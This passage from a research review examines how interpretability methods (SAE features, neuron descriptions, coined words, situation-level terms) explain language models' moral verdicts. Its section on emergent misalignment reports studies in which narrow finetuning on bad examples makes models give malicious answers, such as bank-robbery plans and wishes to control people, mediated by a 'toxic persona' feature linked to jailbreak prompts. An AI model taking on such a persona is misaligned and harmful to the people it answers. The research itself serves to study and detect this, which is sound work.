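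Cases like the medicine sentence would test the earlier stages better. Researchers could vary whether the medicine works and whether the person has permission to take it, in several wordings, and record whether the two changes consistently alter separate inputs to the evaluation circuit. If they do, "benefit" and "theft" are good names for those inputs. If both changes alter the same inputs, by amounts that depend only on how favourable the words are, the model keeps a single running total even before the circuit.

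## Features found without ethical categories chosen in advance

The studies of ethical theories and moral foundations started with categories and looked for them in the model. Researchers can instead start with a model's neurons or SAE features, find out what each one responds to, and only then ask whether an ethical term describes it. This could reveal distinctions that no philosopher or psychologist would have thought to test. Whether it does depends on how well the procedure keeps out human categories and on whether the features come from the model or from the tool used to find them.

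### From an unlabelled feature to a description

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model computes from the medicine sentence, without deciding in advance to look for duty or care. This takes four steps, and human categories can enter at each one.

| Step | What the researcher does | How human categories enter |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the units | Takes single neurons, or trains an SAE on hidden states from a large body of text | An SAE favours distinctions that are common in what people wrote |
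| Select candidates | Runs the model on some prompts and keeps the units that are most active or change most | Someone chose the prompts as examples of dilemmas or of bad behaviour |
| Describe them | Collects the passages that activate each unit most and has a language model write down what they share | The description uses existing words |
| Intervene | Adds or removes the unit's activity and measures the output | A person or a grading model decides which outputs count as wrong |

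Only the SAE's training is free of labels. Neurons have the advantage of being parts of the model itself, but many respond to several unrelated things, which is why researchers train SAEs.

Researchers can test a description of a feature by having a language model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not how the feature affects the model's answer. A plausible description also doesn't show that the model learned the concept. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*,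 cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights also received plausible descriptions.

### What Llama's neurons respond to in moral dilemmas

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) carried out the first three steps with single neurons. They used Transluce, a platform that holds a machine-written description of each neuron in this model. Of their 54 prompts, 17 were dilemmas, policy questions or questions about ethics, 6 were role-playing scenarios, and 31 were versions of the trolley problem. Fifteen of the trolley versions varied how the trolley was diverted, and the other 16 varied who the people were.

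For each prompt, the platform listed tens of thousands of neurons that were unusually active somewhere in the prompt or the model's answer, ranked by how high their activity was relative to their own extreme values. Dasdan and colleagues counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "duty", "harm" or "safety". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense.

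| Prompts | Listed neurons with an ethics label | Median rank of the first one | Share of the top ten with an ethics label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, policy, questions about ethics | 5.1% | 9 | 10% |
| Role-playing scenarios | 5.7% | 9 | 10% |
| Trolley, mechanism varied | 5.3% | 3 | 21% |
| Trolley, people varied | 5.3% | 3 | 20% |

The 5% is hard to interpret because the study included no prompts on non-moral subjects. A question about train timetables might also produce a list in which 5% of the neurons have ethics labels. The higher ranks on trolley problems depend heavily on one neuron, which was in the top ten for all 31 versions and whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. Without its ethics label, the median ranks change from 3 to 6 and 7, and the share of the top ten falls by about half.

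The platform also groups neurons with similar descriptions. For the standard trolley problem, the largest groups concerned medical and scientific terms, trains, mathematics, law and the Bible, and the largest group about ethics ranked eighth. A group about sport was among the ten largest for 8 of the 17 prompts in the first row of the table, including one about abortion. The prompt closest to the medicine sentence was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. For that prompt, groups about medicine, chemistry, death, law and finance were larger than any group about ethics, although one ethics-labelled neuron ranked third among individual neurons.

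### Wording, subject matter and the verdict

Dasdan and colleagues propose that a prompt's surface wording determines which family of features dominates, and that the model then produces its answer within that frame. They call this "frame-conditioned moral computation". They also propose a more specific version, the "vocabulary trap", in which incidental wording changes the verdict or the reasons for it while the morally relevant facts stay the same. For example, the five people in the trolley prompt are "tied up", and one group of active neurons concerned physical restraint and bondage.

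One finding fits the hypothesis. Changing the mechanism, from a lever to a laser sensor or a military order, rearranged the eight highest-ranked neurons more than changing the people did (an average distance of 262 from the standard version, against 233). But neurons that respond to particular words would produce this result even if they had no influence on the verdict. Dasdan and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and three others:

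- The model may need its knowledge of the subject to judge the case. In the medicine sentence, it has to register what medicine does for a dying child.
- A simple comparison of five deaths with one could explain why the model so often recommends diverting the trolley, whatever the mechanism.
- Training may have made the model cautious about choosing between named groups. It recommended diverting the trolley in 11 of the 15 versions that varied the mechanism but only 8 of the 16 that varied the people.

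The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't intervene on any neurons. They also kept only one answer per prompt. Two nearly identical copies of the standard trolley prompt shared only six of their ten highest-ranked neurons, so small differences between prompts may be due to chance.

To test whether the verdict depends on the wording, one could replace "tied up" with "unable to leave the track" and see whether the verdict changes over many repeated answers. If it does, one could then restore the restraint neurons to their original activity while the model reads the new wording. If the old verdict returns, that would show that these neurons carry the effect of the wording.

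### Ethics labels and mechanistic alignment

The 5% does not show that ethical considerations play a small part in the model's verdicts. Dasdan and colleagues point out that an ethics word in a neuron's description is neither necessary nor sufficient for the neuron to carry ethically relevant information. For example, a neuron described as "effective drug treatments" could carry information about whether the medicine will save the child, which matters on almost any moral view. One described as "moral judgement" might respond only to the word "morally" at the end of the sentence, as many SAE features do, and carry no information about the theft.

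They therefore propose a criterion that does not depend on labels. A model is "mechanistically aligned" on a class of moral problems if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its conclusions, and still do when the problems are reworded. A network with no neurons devoted to ethics would qualify if it reached its verdicts through scattered medical, legal and social features that carried the relevant facts. Testing this would require interventions, paraphrases with the same moral content, non-moral controls, repeated answers and human checks of the descriptions.

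The criterion improves on counting labels, but it still depends on ethical theory. Someone has to decide which information is ethically relevant, and theories disagree about that, as they do in the case of taking medicine that the pharmacist was about to throw away. The criterion also allows bad verdicts, since a model would meet it if it reliably registered how many people would survive and then chose the option with fewer survivors.

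### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a discovered feature with large effects on a model's behaviour comes from OpenAI. Training a model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, may also make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect and called it emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note that the effect is surprising because people would describe the training as "producing insecure code" but its result as "being generally evil". They looked inside the model for a description that covers both.

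Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's original training text. They then compared each feature's average activity before and after training on bad examples, over 44 questions likely to elicit malicious answers. The 1,000 features with large increases became candidates. The researchers steered the original model with each candidate, limiting the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

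The most effective of the ten features was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on "jailbreaks", prompts that try to make a model ignore its restrictions by having it play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Six others concerned sarcasm or something close to it, such as satirical bad advice or scathing reviews, and the remaining three concerned fiction and narration. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced such answers. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. That activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas malicious answers appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

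These features cut across the categories of ethical theory. The malicious answers included plans to rob a bank and to counterfeit money, and the researchers also counted expressions of a wish to control people. A moral psychologist might assign these to fairness, authority and care, but the toxic persona feature seems to reflect the kind of character speaking. Virtue ethics comes closest because it judges character, but sarcasm is a manner of speaking, and many sarcastic people are decent. The features also differ in their effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with the satire feature could produce factual errors.

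Wang and colleagues describe their task as relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grading model could detect it, and the extra training was short. Human categories also influenced the result, because people chose the 44 questions and defined what counts as misaligned. The same procedure could have kept other features under a different definition.

### Later tests of persona features

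In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They improved the comparison by training two versions of each model on the same subject, one on harmful advice and one on good advice, so that features for the subject would cancel out. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular words, so the researchers read the feature descriptions and picked about 30 candidates per model by hand.

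About a fifth of these candidates produced misalignment. The most effective, in Gemma 3 27B, responded to attempts to turn the assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice.

Picking features by their descriptions brings human categories back in, but it also gave Vetter and colleagues a way to test whether the descriptions are informative. In three of the models, they steered with 50 random features from the same pool:

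| Model | Hand-picked features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |

The figures are average rates of misaligned answers at each feature's best strength. They show that a machine-written description, despite its limits, helps predict what a feature can do. They are also some evidence that the misalignment doesn't depend mostly on features nobody would recognise, since random features from the pool should have included some of those.

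However, a feature that can produce misalignment does not necessarily cause it after training. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that produced the most misalignment did not repair the misaligned models across all three subjects. The size of a feature's increase during training did not predict its effect either. Che and Li's distinction between controlling a behaviour and contributing to it in normal operation also applies here.

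In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested the contribution more directly and without an SAE. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in hidden states reflects who is supposed to be speaking. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences in four dimensions of the hidden state. The dimensions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 is identical and random dimensions would give less than 0.001.

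Removing these dimensions throughout the training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random dimensions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the persona dimensions existed before the harmful training and that the misalignment depends on them. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate their role in spreading misalignment from one subject to others. Nadaf chose the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers in advance, so the study tests the persona hypothesis without independently rediscovering it.

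None of these experiments measured moral verdicts like those in the medicine sentence. A model that speaks as a villain might recommend robbing a bank and still call the robbery wrong, as fictional villains often do. One could test this by adding the toxic persona feature while the model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and similar sentences. If the verdicts stayed the same, the persona would affect the model's recommendations but not its moral judgements.

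### Different dictionaries for the same model

Two SAEs trained on the same hidden states learn partly different features, which would be unexpected if the features were the model's own units. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that represents it. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, compared with 42% in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a researcher who trains one SAE probably misses features that are just as easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up the hidden states but should not be read as a complete list of what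 the model uses.

How often features reappear across training runs depends on the type and size of the SAE, and the features that vary may matter less than the figures suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing stable features affected the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, punctuation and other surface patterns.

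The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of the space in every run, although the individual directions differed. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one dictionary contains three perpendicular directions of length one: x for theft, y for illness and z for children. Another run might find

u = (−x + 2y + 2z)/3, v = (2x − y + 2z)/3, w = (2x + 2y − z)/3.

These are also perpendicular and of length one, and they span the same three dimensions. But none of them has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with x, y or z, so by the 0.7 criterion the dictionaries share no features. A language model would also describe them differently, since u is most active on texts about sick children that do not involve theft. Removing all three features would have the same effect with either dictionary, but removing only one would not. A claim about such a region can therefore be sound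 even if the names of its features are arbitrary.

The persona results are therefore stronger evidence that models have some set of directions for disreputable speakers than that any particular feature, such as "toxic persona", is one of the model's units. Wang and colleagues drew their ten features from one dictionary. Vetter and colleagues report that three of their four effective Llama features had already appeared in a study by Arditi and Chen, but they used Arditi and Chen's own SAE, so the match doesn't show whether another dictionary would contain these features. The similar feature in Gemma comes from a separate dictionary, and Nadaf used none.

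### Features that split, merge and go missing

Even a feature that recurs in every run may not match its description. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always clear. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell it. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction pointed only about a fifth as strongly towards "starts with S" as the first feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of that information. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the spelling task.

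They call this absorption and trace it to the training objective. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can activate one fewer feature by including "starts with S" in the direction for "short" and leaving the general feature inactive. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the penalty on active features did not eliminate it.

Moral concepts are likely to be vulnerable to this because many are nested. Every murder is a killing, and every perjury is a lie. An SAE could have a feature that seems to represent "harm to a person" but does not activate on murder, because a separate murder feature already includes harm. If a researcher removed the harm feature and the verdict on murder did not change, that would not show that harm plays no part in the verdict.

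Larger dictionaries don't remove the difficulty. *A is for Absorption* describes how a feature for mathematics can split into separate features for algebra and geometry as the dictionary grows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough splitting would eventually reach basic units. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction of the hidden states, so the smaller dictionaries had missed something. Others repeated information that the smaller dictionary already had, sometimes by combining several of its features.

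Such combinations arise because an SAE's training rewards it for using few features at a time. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE on the features of a large dictionary and found that many could be broken down. A feature for Einstein, for instance, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A large dictionary might likewise contain "stealing for a relative" where a smaller one has "stealing" and "relative". The size of the dictionary could then affect whether the model seems to treat duties to family as a separate moral matter. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several.

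### Discovering a concept and then testing it

One reply is that SAEs can be useful without finding a model's basic units. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. SAEs have done poorly at the first, where the researcher has already named the concept. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the hidden states directly. In another, asking a model to include a concept in its answer worked better than steering with an SAE feature.

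In the successes they cite, nobody knew which concept to look for. When a model wrote a rhyming couplet, researchers found a feature for "rabbit" active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further interventions confirmed this. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one. People know what rabbits and sarcasm are, but few would have guessed that sarcasm features could make a model malicious.

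On this view, instability matters less because the SAE supplies only a hypothesis. Once researchers have a candidate concept, they can label new texts for it directly and discard the SAE. Suppose an SAE suggested that verdicts on theft depend on whether the story is told from the thief's point of view. Researchers could write matched stories from both points of view and compare the verdicts, then find the direction that separates the two versions and swap their values along it. An unreliable feature would waste time but would not invalidate the result.

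This is a convincing defence of SAEs as a source of ideas, but it doesn't show that a discovered feature is the model's own, and it works only for concepts that people can label. If people can't describe a feature, they can't write the matched stories, although they can still intervene on it.

### Whether models have atomic features

A more ambitious reply is that the model's own units exist and that researchers have underestimated how well SAEs recover them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each of a model's representations is exactly a weighted sum of feature directions, the kind of sum an SAE approximates, with at most K strengths above zero for any text. They also assume that the strengths can be recovered from the sum and that texts cover the possible combinations of features richly enough. They prove that no other dictionary of directions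 can reproduce the representations exactly with fewer than K features per text, and that any exact dictionary with fewer features in total needs at least 2K for some texts.

In the example with theft, illness and children, a text about theft alone needs only one feature, x, in the first dictionary. In the second it needs all three, because x = (−u + 2v + 2w)/3, and u would need a negative strength, which SAEs don't allow. So if the texts include cases of theft without illness or children, the requirement to use few features favours x, y and z over their mixtures.

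Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also prove that, under further conditions, dictionaries of increasing size recover more and more of these atomic features, beginning with the most common. They tested three consequences on two models that turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features of small dictionaries persist in all larger ones | About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger ones |
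| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26 to 59% matched, against at most 15% for principal components, a standard alternative |
| General features lost through splitting return in larger dictionaries | A feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered |

The third result bears on absorption. The temporary loss disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per text as the largest ones, which suggests that too tight a limit caused it. Chanin and colleagues had found no such fix, but they studied hidden states inside language models and mostly used smaller dictionaries. Nobody has yet shown that the recovery also happens in that setting.

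The results make it harder to dismiss SAE features as artefacts of the tool, but they don't establish the theory's starting assumption that every representation is a sum of atomic features. Atomic features should produce persistent features, but these could also occur if only part of the representation had this structure. The theory also concerns what a model encodes, so a model could have an atomic feature for theft without using it in its verdicts.

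If SAEs find common features first, they will mostly find concepts that are frequent in their training text, and people already have words for most of those. An unfamiliar moral distinction that matters in only a few kinds of case would appear late or not at all. Training on more text about moral disputes could make such a distinction common enough to find, but someone would first have to decide which texts are about morality.

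## Arguments for ethical terms, situation-level terms and new words

Researchers have to name any distinction they find inside a model, and the name affects what readers believe about it. Someone who hears that a hospital's triage model has a "duty" feature will expect the feature to respond to promises, consent and professional obligations, whether or not anyone has tested this. Researchers can use terms from ethics and moral psychology, such as "duty" and "care". They can also name facts of the situation, such as who suffers harm and how many people an act saves, or coin new words for whatever the model distinguishes.

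### The case for ethical terms

The argument for ethical terms can be put like this:

1. Language models learn from text in which people call acts cruel, unfair or dishonest and argue about whether those words apply.
2. It is easier to predict such text with the distinctions behind the words than without them, so models probably encode many of these distinctions.
3. Developers then train models to give answers that people approve of, which makes it likely that verdicts depend on the same distinctions.
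4. People affected by a verdict, and auditors acting for them, need reasons that they can dispute, and people usually dispute verdicts in ethical terms.
5. Psychologists have measured how people respond to ethical categories, so using the same terms allows comparisons between models and people.
6. Explanations of models' verdicts should therefore use ethical terms.

The evidence is much better for the second premise than for the third. For example, the experiments on moral foundations showed that the foundations can be distinguished in hidden states, but not that verdicts depend on them.

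People need reasons they can dispute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the needs that led Anthropic's interpretability team to concentrate on present-day safety work. But a reason that people can dispute may still be false. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that rejects a claim, and the office explains that the model judged the claimant dishonest because her form was late. She can reply that she was in hospital. If the model actually responded to the word "late", she may win her appeal, but the model will reject the next late form as well.

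The main objection to familiar labels is that they encourage confirmation bias. Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks, and that this distorts their judgement of whether a concept they have labelled "safety" matches their own concept of safety. An auditor might then approve a medical chatbot because a probe labelled "respects consent" gives high readings on every transcript, when the probe only detects mentions of consent forms.

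Defenders of ethical terms can answer that a public meaning makes a label easier to refute. Any English speaker can describe a patient who never agreed to an operation, leave out the word "consent", and check whether the probe responds. A label that means "whatever this feature responds to" can never be wrong. This is a good answer for auditors who run such tests, preferably on cases written by critics of the model, but it doesn't help people who only read the label.

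### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues picture two overlapping sets, H for the concepts that people have and M for the concepts that machines have. Their example of a concept that may belong only to M comes from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2016 its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised experts, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. Ordinary words seem safe for concepts in the overlap, but Hewitt and colleagues expect that careful inspection would reveal differences even there. Their case for new words, or neologisms, is roughly this:

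1. People and machines have different concepts, even where the concepts seem to match.
2. A familiar word leads readers to assume that what is true of the human concept is also true of the machine's.
3. A new word does not, so readers have to find out what it covers.
4. People can combine a word with other words in a sentence, which is awkward with a long description and impossible with a list of numbers.
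5. So researchers should coin new words for machine concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the first premise and offer examples more than evidence. A model's concepts almost certainly differ somewhat from ours, but two people's concepts of fairness also differ. The difference matters only if it affects the cases in question. If a model's concept of theft differs from ours only for software licences, "theft" is still a good word for explaining the medicine verdict.

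They also answer four opposing views:

| Opposing view | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Larger models will come to share our concepts | Some inputs will still mislead only machines, and systems that surpass people will have concepts that people lack |
| We already have all the words we need | A description in existing words may exist, but it can be too long to use in conversation |
| We need a complete map of the model's circuits | Such a map doesn't scale to large models, and biologists who mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system still don't understand the worm |
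| We should aim for exact mechanisms, without abstraction | No level of detail is obviously right, and people need reusable concepts to communicate |

If, as in the second answer, ordinary language can describe any machine concept at sufficient length, new words are only a convenience, like having the word "house" instead of describing a house each time. Researchers could explain a verdict by saying that the model distinguishes phrases in which someone ends up better off from phrases in which someone ends up worse off. They would need a new word for this distinction only if they had to refer to it often.

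Chess provides the best precedent for learning a machine's concepts. According to Hewitt and colleagues, earlier researchers had found signs of familiar concepts, such as king safety, in chess programs. Schut and colleagues (2023) instead looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people but teachable, and taught them to grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. Hewitt and colleagues emphasise that a concept has to be just beyond what a learner can grasp alone, and champions were the people most likely to be close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from it.

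The chess precedent applies only partly to morality. A grandmaster can test a new idea by seeing whether it wins games. If a model drew an unfamiliar moral distinction, people might learn to predict where the model would apply it, but they would have no comparable way to test whether it was better than their own.

### Training a new word

Hewitt and colleagues propose to add new words to the model's own vocabulary. The researcher adds a word w, gives it a new embedding E_w (the list of numbers that stands for the word at the model's input) and leaves everything else in the model fixed. The training data consist of prompts x that contain w, each with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training then looks for

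min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r),

where the loss L falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

The chosen responses determine what the word means. They can reflect what people want, such as answers of a certain length, or what the model prefers. To define "good" with a subscript M, Hewitt and colleagues had Google's Gemma model rate several of its own answers to each question, then used the highest-rated as the chosen response and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. When asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma wrote answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for "extremely not good" answers, it wrote answers that averaged 3.2, and the published example is a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. The difference is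 small, partly because Gemma rates most answers 4, but the example suggests that Gemma rates refusals as bad answers.

The method worked well in a larger study by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained new words for seven kinds of answer in a small version of Gemma, using 2,100 examples for each. They also asked the model what each word meant, which they call self-verbalisation. To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

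| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description of the word | Best single-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Longer than usual | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For the word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means something like "brief" to these models but not to people.

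This finding should worry anyone who relies on a model's description of its own moral concepts. People noticed "lack" because it looked odd. If a model had given "fairness" as a synonym for a word that produced evenly formatted lists, few people would have questioned it. Testing the synonym in a prompt would not reveal the problem, because "fairness" would have the expected effect on the model. Researchers would also have to show people the answers and ask whether "fairness" describes them.

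These experiments show that new words can communicate human concepts to a model. They are weaker evidence about concepts that only machines have, because people chose all seven kinds of answer. As with steering, the word's effect does not show that the model normally uses the concept, because the new embedding never appears in ordinary prompts.

For an auditor, a new word is useless until someone connects it to reasons. Suppose researchers coin "glim" for the distinction between phrases in which someone ends up better off and those in which someone ends up worse off. An auditor who hears only that the medicine sentence had positive glim has no reason to object to. Hewitt and colleagues could reply that people learn words from examples, and that they count a new word as a success only if it helps people communicate something useful. After seeing fifty phrases with high and low glim, an auditor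 could start to predict it and ask whether it should influence moral verdicts. But by then the auditor would have learned which facts raise and lower glim, and could explain the verdict by citing those facts.

### Facts of the situation

Explaining verdicts by the facts they depend on has a precedent in psychology. The legal scholar John Mikhail argues in *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007) that people judge acts much as they judge whether sentences are grammatical, by applying rules they cannot state. The mind first works out the structure of the act, including what caused what, which effects were bad for someone, and whether the agent intended each effect as an end, used it as a means or merely foresaw it. It then applies rules that resemble parts of criminal law to decide whether the act is permissible. On this theory, people object to the footbridge push but not to the switch because only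 the push uses someone as a means.

An auditor can use this level of description without accepting Mikhail's theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that the medicine would save the child and that the pharmacist did not consent, while disagreeing about how much each fact matters. A researcher can change one such fact at a time in the prompt. An explanation based on which facts affect the verdict, and by how much, therefore favours neither theory and is easy to test. In Dietrich and List's terms, it identifies which properties matter and how they combine.

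However, some terms at this level are less neutral than they look. Philosophers and psychologists have found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the agent cared equally little about it. This is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests for it in three open models, before and after finetuning as assistants.

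The study used 80 short scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether the agent caused the effect intentionally, and gave 283 ratings per scenario. The comparison figures for people come from an earlier study in which 22 participants rated 20 of the scenarios.

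| | Gap before finetuning | Harmful effects, after | Helpful effects, after | Gap after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Smaller and larger models showed the same pattern, with gaps after finetuning ranging from 1.70 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 6.07 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that finetuning introduces the bias. But the original models may instead have been poor at using the rating scale, and would then have shown little difference between any two kinds of scenario. Testing them on scenarios in which the agent plainly did or did not intend the effect would help to decide between these explanations.

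To locate the effect, Raimondi and colleagues ran each scenario through the original model up to a chosen layer, then passed the hidden state to the finetuned model for the remaining layers. At the best layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. They infer that the bias is in a small set of middle and late layers and that this patching removes it "surgically".

The experiment does not support such a precise claim. Replacing the whole hidden state at layer 15 also discards everything that finetuning changed in layers 1 to 14. The patched models' scores on four general benchmarks averaged only about 1 percentage point lower than those of the finetuned models, but Mistral's score fell 10 points on a test of truthfulness and rose 6 on a test of knowledge. Both changes brought Mistral's scores closer to those of its original version, so the patch seems to undo much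 of what finetuning changed, including the Knobe effect.

The ratings matter more than the patching for the choice of vocabulary. In Mikhail's theory, whether someone intended an effect helps to determine whether the act was wrong. The Knobe effect suggests that the badness of an effect also influences whether people, and finetuned models, call it intended. An auditor who measures "intention" by asking the model, or by training a probe on its ratings, will therefore partly measure disapproval. Defining intention by what the text says is safer. For example, one could compare a scenario in which Bill releases the gadget in order to kill people with one in which he merely knows that it will kill people, and keep the deaths the same.

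### A model built from situation-level terms

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) built a small network, with two layers and about 104,000 parameters, that takes facts of the situation as input rather than sentences. They trained it on choices from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. The network has one input for each of 23 kinds of character in each group, and each input combines the kind of character, how many there are and which group they are in. It predicted 77% of the choices in scenarios it was not trained on.

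Goel and colleagues estimated how much each kind of character affected the network's decision, using 20,000 artificial scenarios and controlling for the size of the groups. Adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the probability that the network would spare it by 12 percentage points, and adding a girl raised it by 9. Adding a criminal lowered the probability by 10 points, and adding an old woman lowered it by 6.

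They also calculated a weight for each kind of character from the network's choices between pairs, with a man counting as 1. To predict the network's choice, they added up the weights in each group and picked the group with the larger total. This matched the network's choice in 92.1% of 350,000 test scenarios, compared with 77.7% for always giving the more common answer. A single total for each group therefore describes this network well. Calling the network "consequentialist" would convey less and would be partly misleading, because utilitarians do not count a criminal's life for less.

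The study cannot show that networks discover these terms for themselves, because Goel and colleagues designed the inputs on the assumption that moral decisions depend on who is affected, how many and on which side. A language model has to extract such facts from sentences and may extract something else. Even for this small network, the account of its internal workings is incomplete. One could tell from 45 neurons in the second layer which group had the larger total, with 95% accuracy, but removing these neurons lowered the network's agreement with the rule only from 92.1% to 90.8%, a loss of about 8% of its advantage over always giving the more common answer.

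### Translating hidden states into text

One might hope to avoid choosing a vocabulary by having a model translate hidden states into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to do this with two adapted copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns a hidden state h into a short description z. A reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the hidden state. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

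‖h − ĥ‖²,

so a description is good to the extent that the reconstructor can recover the hidden state from it.

This formula doesn't require the description to be in readable English. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the readable English comes from two other parts of the training. Both copies are first trained on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned from those summaries. If the summaries describe dilemmas in terms of duties, the verbaliser probably will too.

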